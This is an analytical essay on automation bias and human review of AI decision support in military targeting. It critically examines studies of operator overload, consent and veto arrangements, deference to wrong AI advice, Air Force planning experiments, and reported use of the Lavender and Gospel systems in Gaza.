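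They dropped the ranking from the next prototype anyway. The software would still rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, but a person would compare the rest unaided. Maven, by contrast, ranks the weapons it proposes. Software can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a depot, but the best choice of aircraft may depend on something an officer heard that morning. The students never had to ask whether the target was genuine. In strike approval, a mistake about that does more harm than a poor choice of weapon.

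Cummings tested 42 Navy personnel on a two-screen simulation. They monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirected some of them to new targets, and answered questions that arrived by instant message. With 16 missiles, they scored significantly lower on three measures of performance. Their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, also fell in the main analysis. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), an earlier account, reports no significant effect of workload on awareness, so the drop in performance is the firmer result. The simulation listed possible missiles without recommending one, so the test measured overload rather than automation bias.

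Cummings repeatedly told the participants that redirecting missiles came first and that answering instant messages was their least important task. She did not expect that many of them would still answer every message before turning to an urgent target. People who were still typing replies ten seconds after an alert tended to score worse overall, though the correlation was moderate (−0.29) and she had not planned the analysis. Staff in a targeting cell also handle chat and telephone calls, and a question from a superior is probably harder to ignore than one from an experimenter.

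A review of such studies by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reports that one operator could control 12 Tomahawk missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves in that test. For armed drones attacking air defences, the same review puts the limit at about five. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a later study of automated vehicles, finds that estimates still range from two to 12, largely because researchers have not distinguished watching vehicles from intervening in what they do. None of these numbers can be converted into a limit on targets per reviewer.

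Another result from the Navy test may be more useful. Performance dropped sharply once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. For a reviewer, that share is

targets per hour × minutes per target ÷ 60.

If each target takes 14 minutes, three targets an hour keep a reviewer busy for 42 minutes, or 70% of the time. A fourth raises this to 93%. All four still fit within the hour, but one confusing record or telephone call would put the reviewer behind. The 70% figure comes from people controlling missiles, so a command would have to test whether it also holds for people reading target records.

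### Consent or veto

Researchers call it management by consent when software waits for a person to approve each action, and management by exception when the software goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. Under management by exception, a person who is busy with something else in effect approves the action.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 participants, including students, reserve officer cadets and active-duty personnel, supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each participant used one of four displays: a table of times, a coloured timeline, a timeline with advice on avoiding busy periods, or a version in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself. The last version gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. It produced the best performance on several measures, but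 it also led to more mistaken destruction of friendly targets. Cummings and Mitchell saw evidence of automation bias among the people who used it.

Twelve people completed two sessions each, for a total of 24 sessions and an average of three per combination of display and workload. One careless participant could therefore account for much of the difference. The experiment also had no version in which the software prepared each attack and then waited for consent, so it does not directly compare consent with a veto.

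Ruff and colleagues compared requiring a person's consent with giving them a veto, in a study of people controlling up to four drones. According to the 2007 review, consent gave better awareness, performance and trust. Cummings and Mitchell mention a follow-up study by Ruff's group that found no difference in awareness or performance.

Requiring an operator's consent does not guarantee that the operator checks the plan. In experiments by Dunlap and colleagues, which the review also covers, operators could accept or reject plans for four, six or eight armed drones. They drifted into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

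Cummings, Bruni and colleagues conclude that letting a system act unless its operator vetoes the action can suit a task such as shutting down a reactor that is close to failure, where the danger of waiting is clear. They consider this arrangement dangerous in military command, where much is uncertain and people are more likely to let a wrong decision through. But they also warn that requiring the operator's consent before the system acts can overload someone who has many vehicles to control.

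Their main combat example, the Patriot, is weaker than the laboratory evidence. They write that crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer, but Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives 10 seconds. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown put the time at about a minute and found that the crew had launched the missile themselves.

The choice between consent and a veto matters most when staff run out of time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and staff can review only 600 before the deadline. If the errors are spread evenly, those 600 include 30 wrong targets, and staff who catch 60% of them miss 12. The other 400 include 20 more, which go ahead under a veto system but not if each strike requires consent.

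| What happens to the 400 unreviewed targets | Wrong targets struck | Correct targets not struck |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: nobody approves them, so no strike takes place | 12 | 380 |
| Veto: nobody stops them, so the strikes go ahead | 32 | 0 |
| Consent, but staff approve them unread to meet the deadline | 32 | 0 |

American strike approval requires consent, so it belongs in the first or last row. Both rows have the same formal rule, but they differ in whether commanders will accept 380 delayed strikes. Delays are easier to accept for fixed sites than for missile launchers about to fire.

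A veto may also change how responsible people feel. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people attach less blame to harmful inaction than to harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Under a veto, letting a wrong strike go ahead is inaction. Cummings argues more broadly that a computer interface can be a "moral buffer" that distances its user from the consequences. Her case relies partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people more readily gave what they thought were electric shocks when they could not see the person receiving them. This analogy applies to any weapon fired from far away, with or without decision support software.

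### Machine-written attack plans

Newer software can both rank weapons and write whole plans. The US Air Force has tested such software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second took place over two weeks in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. It brought together military operators, software companies and researchers from the Air Force's human performance laboratory.

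Human staff and software each planned how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster per plan, but adds that not all of its plans would have worked. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines created 30 times more options than people did. That ratio is much larger than ten plans to three, so the two reports must use different counts.

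The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts a measured account of the results by Major General Robert Claude, who disclosed the faulty plans, with a press release from a few days earlier. In the release, a colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

The software's results look much better in the third experiment. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best system's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told the Air Force that his team had observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that this contrasts with earlier tests.

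The comparison is between the best of several machines and typical human performance. The scenario also involved several armed services and was "not typically covered in Air Force training", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Staff who had practised such a problem would probably have scored higher than 48%. How much the 97% means depends on who judged the plans and how strictly.

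Even at 97%, faulty plans would reach users regularly. If each plan has an independent 3% chance of being unworkable, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one bad plan is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

An officer choosing from such sets would face a bad option in about one of every four decisions. The DASH percentages describe the quality of the plans, not how often officers catch the bad ones. To measure that, experimenters would have to plant a faulty plan, such as one in which an aircraft runs out of fuel on the way home, and count how many officers choose it.

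The speed figures also leave out the time needed to read the plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff in Las Vegas needed to write three. An officer who reads only the top option saves that time but relies on the machine's ranking, as the students did in the Tomahawk test. The targets in the second experiment were given in advance, so its results are little evidence of whether a faster planner would notice that one of them was a school.

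### What a deadline does

There is evidence that a deadline can make people rely on software because they have no time for anything else, but also that it can make them ignore the software because they have no time to consult it.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, is the study closest to strike planning. Its 16 participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions and could call on an automated planner. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to start again. Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would call the planner (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42 times). Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 67%.

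The planner's solutions were seldom the best available, but they always met the essential requirements, so using the planner more was not automation bias. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the hurried and unhurried versions. The participant with the best score under time pressure accepted the automated plan and then improved one part of it by hand. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had felt too pressured to think of it.

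An experiment must include some wrong advice to test whether haste makes people accept errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the images again at least two weeks later with a prediction from an AI model. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images.

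The AI improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had answered correctly without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong prediction. These reversals were no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting answers were further from the truth.

The pathologists also moved their estimates towards the machine's figure. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

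(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 70% and the expert settles on 55%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure. They acknowledge that giving equal weight to independent advice can be rational, so the reversals are better evidence of bias than the averaging. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

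Averaging of this kind could affect casualty estimates. An analyst who would have expected 12 casualties but sees 6 on the screen might settle on 9. If the threshold for referring a strike to a higher commander is 10, this strike would not be referred. However, a pathologist can examine the whole image, while a casualty analyst may have only the software's figure and an old population table.

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion column by Gupta (2026), reports a much larger effect from a 2026 study by researchers at the Wharton School. Gupta writes that people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three quarters of the time, and that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a wrong answer rather than override it. Tripled odds would raise a 50% chance of deferring to 75%, and a 75% chance to 90%, so the number of errors would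 not triple. Gupta does not describe the task, the number of participants or how well people did in 30 seconds without the assistant. His summary is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how often trained military staff would catch errors.

Older findings also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people relied on it less when time was critical. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task. They don't establish which features of a task matter, but the experiments offer some clues.

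One factor in how a deadline affects reviewers is how long the advice takes to check. A 30-second limit leaves time to look at the picture inside a yellow box, but a reviewer who would need to open five intelligence reports has to accept or reject the label without checking it. Requesting advice also takes time, and people in a rush may forget to do it when the software requires it, as in the missile-planning study. They cannot overlook a label that is already on the map.

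The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people form a judgment before they see the advice. Someone in a hurry who has already decided may stick with that decision and ignore the machine. If the machine's answer comes first, it becomes the starting point, and haste leaves little time to move away from it. The pathologists had made their independent estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's prediction, so they may not have had a fresh judgment to defend. Strike reviewers are usually in a similar position, because targets reach them already labeled.

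Finally, people are less accurate on their own when rushed, so relying more on software under a deadline can be calibrated trust. Suppose that software is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time when given an afternoon has good reason to overrule it. If a 30-second limit cuts the reviewer's accuracy to 60%, following the software gives better results on average. The pathology study could separate calibrated trust from automation bias because it also tested the experts under a time limit without the AI.

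This argument for deferring to the software is weaker for planned strikes, because an officer can often postpone the decision instead of choosing between the software and a hurried judgment. The experiments with short time limits are more relevant to dynamic targeting.

### Why steady accuracy lowers vigilance

People also stop checking for reasons other than deadlines. Lyell and Coiera found that constantly accurate aids led to more automation bias errors than aids of varying accuracy, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that higher accuracy itself increases the bias. The comparison does not quite show that, because the aids differed in how steady their accuracy was as well as in its average. Users of an aid that is sometimes inaccurate are regularly reminded to check, and those reminders may affect the bias more than average accuracy does.

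Reviewers also find fewer errors per hour as the software improves. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always exposes a wrong target. If 5% of targets are wrong, a reviewer finds one for every 200 minutes of work on average. If 1% are wrong, it takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A reviewer who has found nothing for two working days will struggle to give the next record the same attention, particularly when more are waiting. Dunlap's drone operators seem to have experienced something similar, since the proposals they accepted automatically were usually correct.

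Better software can still reduce the number of wrong targets that are approved, provided the share of errors that reviewers catch does not fall too far. The laboratory results make some fall likely, but they don't show how large it would be among lawyers and intelligence analysts who know that a mistake could kill people.

A long run of correct proposals is also a poor guide to the next one if the source of the targets changes. Staff might spend a week reviewing sites that analysts rechecked recently and find nearly all of them correct, which would teach them to trust the screen. If the list then moves on to records that nobody has updated for years, the share of wrong targets could rise sharply while the screen looks the same.

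## Experiments on following AI advice about targets

A few researchers have given participants wrong advice about whether something is an enemy and counted how often the participants accepted it. The rates differ widely, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Ten aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Everyone started with five untimed practice pictures and learned after each one whether they had been right.

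Ten test pictures followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the first five, something partly obscured the aircraft. The second five were harder, and one of the clues could be completely hidden. After most answers, the respondent received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct. About half of the recommendations were therefore wrong, including about half of those from the supposedly well-tested AI, but respondents didn't know this.

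Respondents changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the description mentioned extensive testing, they followed human analysts most often, but when testing was still under way, they followed the AI more often than the human. People who did well on the practice questions relied less on the AI. Those with five correct answers changed their answer after 18% of its recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those with none.

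The task was hard for most people. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. A respondent who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, which makes many of these changes weak evidence of automation bias.

### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn also tested how knowledge of AI affects deference. They built an index from two quiz questions, exposure to news and conversations about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those at the top.

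They compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it, while someone who knows a little may expect too much of it. People with more experience have seen it fail.

The explanation is plausible, but the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, so a respondent who corrected a mistake counts the same as one who gave up a right answer. Horowitz and Kahn provide some better evidence in an appendix. Among people with weak practice scores, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which looks like calibrated trust.

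The top of the curve is also based on few respondents. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing beginners with people of average knowledge than for describing how experts behave.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of these trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

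Both percentages are low partly because they include the half of the trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rates, to 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

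A third way of counting, closer to what matters for a reviewer, includes only the cases where wrong advice contradicted a person's first answer. In a choice between two answers, this happens only when the first answer was right. The table below shows the same errors as a share of three different totals. The second and third rows are estimates, which assume that half of the advice was wrong and that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice (52% for the public and 77% for the cadets).

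| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9%) | 20 of 516 (4%) |
| Trials with wrong advice | 143 of about 796 (18%) | 20 of about 258 (8%) |
| Trials with wrong advice and a right first answer | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

Subtracting these rates from 100% does not give the share of wrong advice that people caught. If a cadet first mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI made the same mistake, the cadet kept the wrong answer, and Kahn and colleagues counted this as rejecting wrong advice. On the same assumptions, the cadets ended with the right answer in about 69% of the trials with wrong advice, and the public in about 34%. Tossing a coin would give the right answer 50% of the time. The time limit probably made first answers less accurate than in practice, so the true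 figures may be lower.

### How much correct advice did they reject?

Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

The published counts do not support this. If half of the advice was correct, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and Kahn and colleagues classify 229 of those, or 89%, as aversion. But the cadets had answered 77% of the practice pictures correctly, so in most of those 229 trials they must have been right already and kept their answer because the AI's advice matched it. The same problem affects the public's figure, since 718 of about 796 trials with correct advice count as aversion.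 Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, but it also counts many people who agreed with the AI.

A rough correction suggests that the cadets may have been better than the public at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, which would support the paper's general claim about calibrated trust better than its own figure does. By subtraction, cadets switched to correct advice in about 29 trials and the public in about 78. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 59 of the cadets' trials with correct advice began with a mistake. On that assumption, the cadets corrected about half of their mistakes and the public about 20%. Even if the time limit had cut the cadets' accuracy to 60%, they would have corrected about 28%.

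The paper also gives two different sets of switching rates and doesn't explain why. In its tables of summary statistics, the public switched after 23% of recommendations and the cadets after 14%. In the text, the rates are 11.6% and 6.5%. The cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public in both sets, but it is uncertain how often either group switched.

### Did training make the difference?

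Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting, decision-making and AI makes appropriate use more likely, though they say they cannot prove this. Cadets were not randomly assigned to the training, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

The most obvious explanation for the gap between the groups is skill at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing, even though the practice pictures had no time limit. Some respondents may not have understood the task, and others may have answered carelessly. Careless answers can look like automation bias. If three in ten people chose their final answer at random, they would switch half the time, which alone would produce a switching rate of 15%. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes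 only part of the effect of skill.

The surveys also took place three years apart. Horowitz and Kahn questioned the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. By May 2025, a 22-year-old student had probably seen one invent a source or get a sum wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is true of identifying the aircraft in the pictures, but the experiment tested whether people would believe the adviser. Their regression found no significant effect of AI background, but it tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed the curved one that Horowitz and Kahn found. A new survey of civilian students in the same year as the cadets would resolve much of this uncertainty.

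The more careful cadets may also have been more likely to respond. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points, and fewer than half completed the survey. The cadets all attended one American academy but were compared with members of the public from nine countries. Their result also depends on only 20 errors. In the regression, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of the public's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%.

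One result does fit the training explanation. The cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as extensively tested and 4.6% of those from advisers described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Officers should ask how thoroughly a system has been tested, but the descriptions in this experiment were misleading because both kinds of adviser were wrong half the time. The cadets adjusted their trust to a claim about reliability, and they would presumably do the same if a vendor exaggerated how reliable its system was.

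The cadets also responded almost alike to AI and human advisers, switching after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones. Part of the behavior described in the study as automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, which would exist in a targeting cell without any software.

Participants in the survey had nothing at stake. The survey also could not measure omission errors, because the trial ended with the participant's first answer when no adviser gave advice.

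The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues seems to be the first large one to give a military group wrong AI advice about a target's identity, though its participants had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues go too far in describing their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, because Cummings and Mitchell had already seen signs of it in a drone experiment that included active-duty personnel.

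### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred much more in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first, 135 undergraduates took part in a simulated drone mission alongside a humanoid robot. The experimenters showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

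In each of 12 trials, the student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. The robot then agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the student was right. The student answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

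The students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The second experiment paired each of 423 online participants with one of three virtual robots. After the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The decisions to fire or withdraw followed a similar pattern.

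The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might also have guessed it was faulty because it disagreed so often, and they call the deference "overtrust". Measured against the robot's real accuracy, that is correct. Whether the participants were unreasonable depends on what they believed about it. If a person is right with probability a and the robot with probability q, and their errors are independent, the chance that the robot is right when they disagree is

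q(1 − a) ÷ [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a].

If a student is right 72% of the time and the robot answers at random, the robot has a 28% chance of being right when they disagree, so switching to its answer is usually a mistake. If the student believes the robot is right 90% of the time, the chance is 78%, and switching makes sense. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They had little chance to learn otherwise, because nobody told them which answers were correct. A robot with 90% accuracy would disagree with such a student about four times in 12 trials. A random robot would disagree about six times, which wouldn't look very different.

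The overtrust therefore began with a belief that a talking machine "programmed to process imagery" must be good at it. Soldiers who know a system's test results may start with a more accurate belief, but they also often get no feedback on their decisions.

Participants were less likely to change their minds when they had identified people as civilians than when they had identified them as enemies. That is mildly reassuring, since mistaking civilians for enemies can get them killed. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military target identification, and they recommend repeating the work with trained people and realistic procedures.

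### Why the rates differ

The published rates cannot be compared directly. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals as a share of disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn report them as a share of all recommendations, including those that matched the respondent's answer. With random advice and two possible answers, about half of the recommendations contradict the respondent's first answer. If respondents never switched when the advice agreed with them, the rate per disagreement would be about twice the overall rate.

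| Experiment | Participants | Changed their answer, of all advice | Changed their answer, of advice that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 23% | up to 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young adults | 23% | up to 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 14% | up to 28% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 135 students | about 30% | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 adults | about 35% | 67% |

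The figures for Kahn and colleagues come from the tables in their paper and include human advisers and the harder rounds. With the lower rate given in the paper's text, the cadets' maximum would be 13%. The table shows that much of the gap between 3.9% and 67% comes from the choice of denominator, but a real difference remains, especially between the cadets and Holbrook's participants.

Whether people could check the AI's answer probably best explains the difference in results. In the easier West Point rounds, the clues were in the picture, and a cadet who knew them could see that the AI was wrong. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. The pathologists in the experiment on tumour cells could study the whole image, and they gave up a right answer in only about 7% of cases.

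*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a dilemma with no correct answer. In the study, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises for three months. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, these changes show influence rather than automation bias, but they make it hard to describe military cadets as generally resistant to machine advice.

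How the adviser is presented seems to matter less. Holbrook's robot talked, gestured and repeated its objection if the participant held firm, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was a line of text. But in the second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants reversed their decisions after 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed its answer in a text box, compared with 68% or 69% for the talking versions.

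Uncertainty affects whether individuals change their answers. In Holbrook's first experiment, students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed. Uncertainty explains the differences between studies less well. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents did barely better than chance on the practice questions, yet they switched less often than Holbrook's more accurate students. They had received feedback on their practice answers and could look at the aircraft, so they may have felt surer than they should have.

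A Maven reviewer who looks at the picture inside a yellow box is in a situation more like the cadets', while one who reads a language model's summary is in a situation more like that of Holbrook's students.

### Serving officers and soldiers

Students and cadets are easier to recruit than officers who approve strikes, but Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied more senior people. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he describes varying nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies, including how forces use them, for what outcomes and with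 what oversight.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of working with such machines in a war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. This suggests that officers do not embrace AI uncritically, but the study recorded their attitudes and did not test whether they would catch a wrong target. The pilots in the engine-fire trials sounded more cautious in a questionnaire than they were in the simulator. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warns that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them, so scepticism in a survey may not lead to a refusal in practice.

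The strongest evidence against widespread automation bias comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, which describes two experiments with a replica of a decision support system used in targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

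In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what is probably the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information eliminated the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias but urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations. He thinks the growing number of targets that software can produce is a more profound risk than deference to software.

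Because the experiment used military personnel and a realistic interface, it is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's. But soldiers without that preference may still miss the machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 60% of strikes proposed by human analysts and 50% of those proposed by software. They are warier of the software, but if they can't tell its good proposals from its bad ones, they still approve half of the bad ones. Their greater wariness of the software may also be sensible, rather than a sign of aversion, if the human analysts are more reliable.

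The same distinction applies to the result on explanations. If more detail raises approval from 50% to 60% for good and bad proposals alike, more wrong targets pass. If it helps officers tell the two apart, approval should rise for good proposals and fall for bad ones. The abstract's phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests that officers did get better at telling them apart, but the abstract doesn't include the share of bad proposals they rejected.

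## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two decision support systems in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and Gospel proposed buildings and other sites as targets. Accounts of these systems describe officers accepting many proposals with little checking. *Black Box Warfare*, however, reports that Israeli personnel were wary of a replica targeting system.

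Most public information about these systems comes from anonymous soldiers and officials. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, relies on six intelligence officers. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for its December 2024 investigation. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on The New York Times' interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The same officer could appear in more than one of these investigations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

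### What the systems produced

Before the war, Israeli intelligence kept a "target bank", a database of sites and people with locations as specific as one floor of an apartment building. The Post's sources said analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. Within days of the war's start, the air force had struck a large share of these targets.

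Gospel helped refill the target bank. Its algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for signs of targets, such as disturbed farmland where Hamas may have buried a rocket launcher. An analyst vets the proposals, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the software produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At 100 a day, Gospel would have produced only about 2,700 in the 27 days since the 7 October attack. Either the rate had risen a great deal, or the 12,000 included targets that Gospel had not found.

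Lavender compared people in Gaza with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine, the system gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could often changing phones or addresses. People who scored above a chosen threshold became potential targets.

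The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Three people also described the scores to the Post.

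Some evidence also supports the military's description. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including a database code-named Lavender. Both descriptions could be accurate if the database held names that a scoring program had selected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes the military's November 2023 acknowledgement of "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

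### What reviewers had to check

In earlier wars, an officer who proposed killing someone at home had to gather evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and work out when he was there. After 7 October, the military treated every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, regardless of rank. +972's sources said intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen Lavender names by hand and found that 90% were correct. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

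For a suspected junior militant, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was male. Officers assumed that a woman on the list had to be a mistake, because the armed wings have no women. Four of +972's main claims come from different people:

| Claim | Who made it | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four officers | No such kill list exists |
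| Review took about 20 seconds per target | "B.", a senior officer, describing his own work | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| About 10% of the people marked were not militants | B. and others, citing the internal check | No system predicts who is a terrorist |
| 15 or 20 civilians could die for one junior militant | Two officers, one for each figure | Officers assess the expected harm for each target individually |

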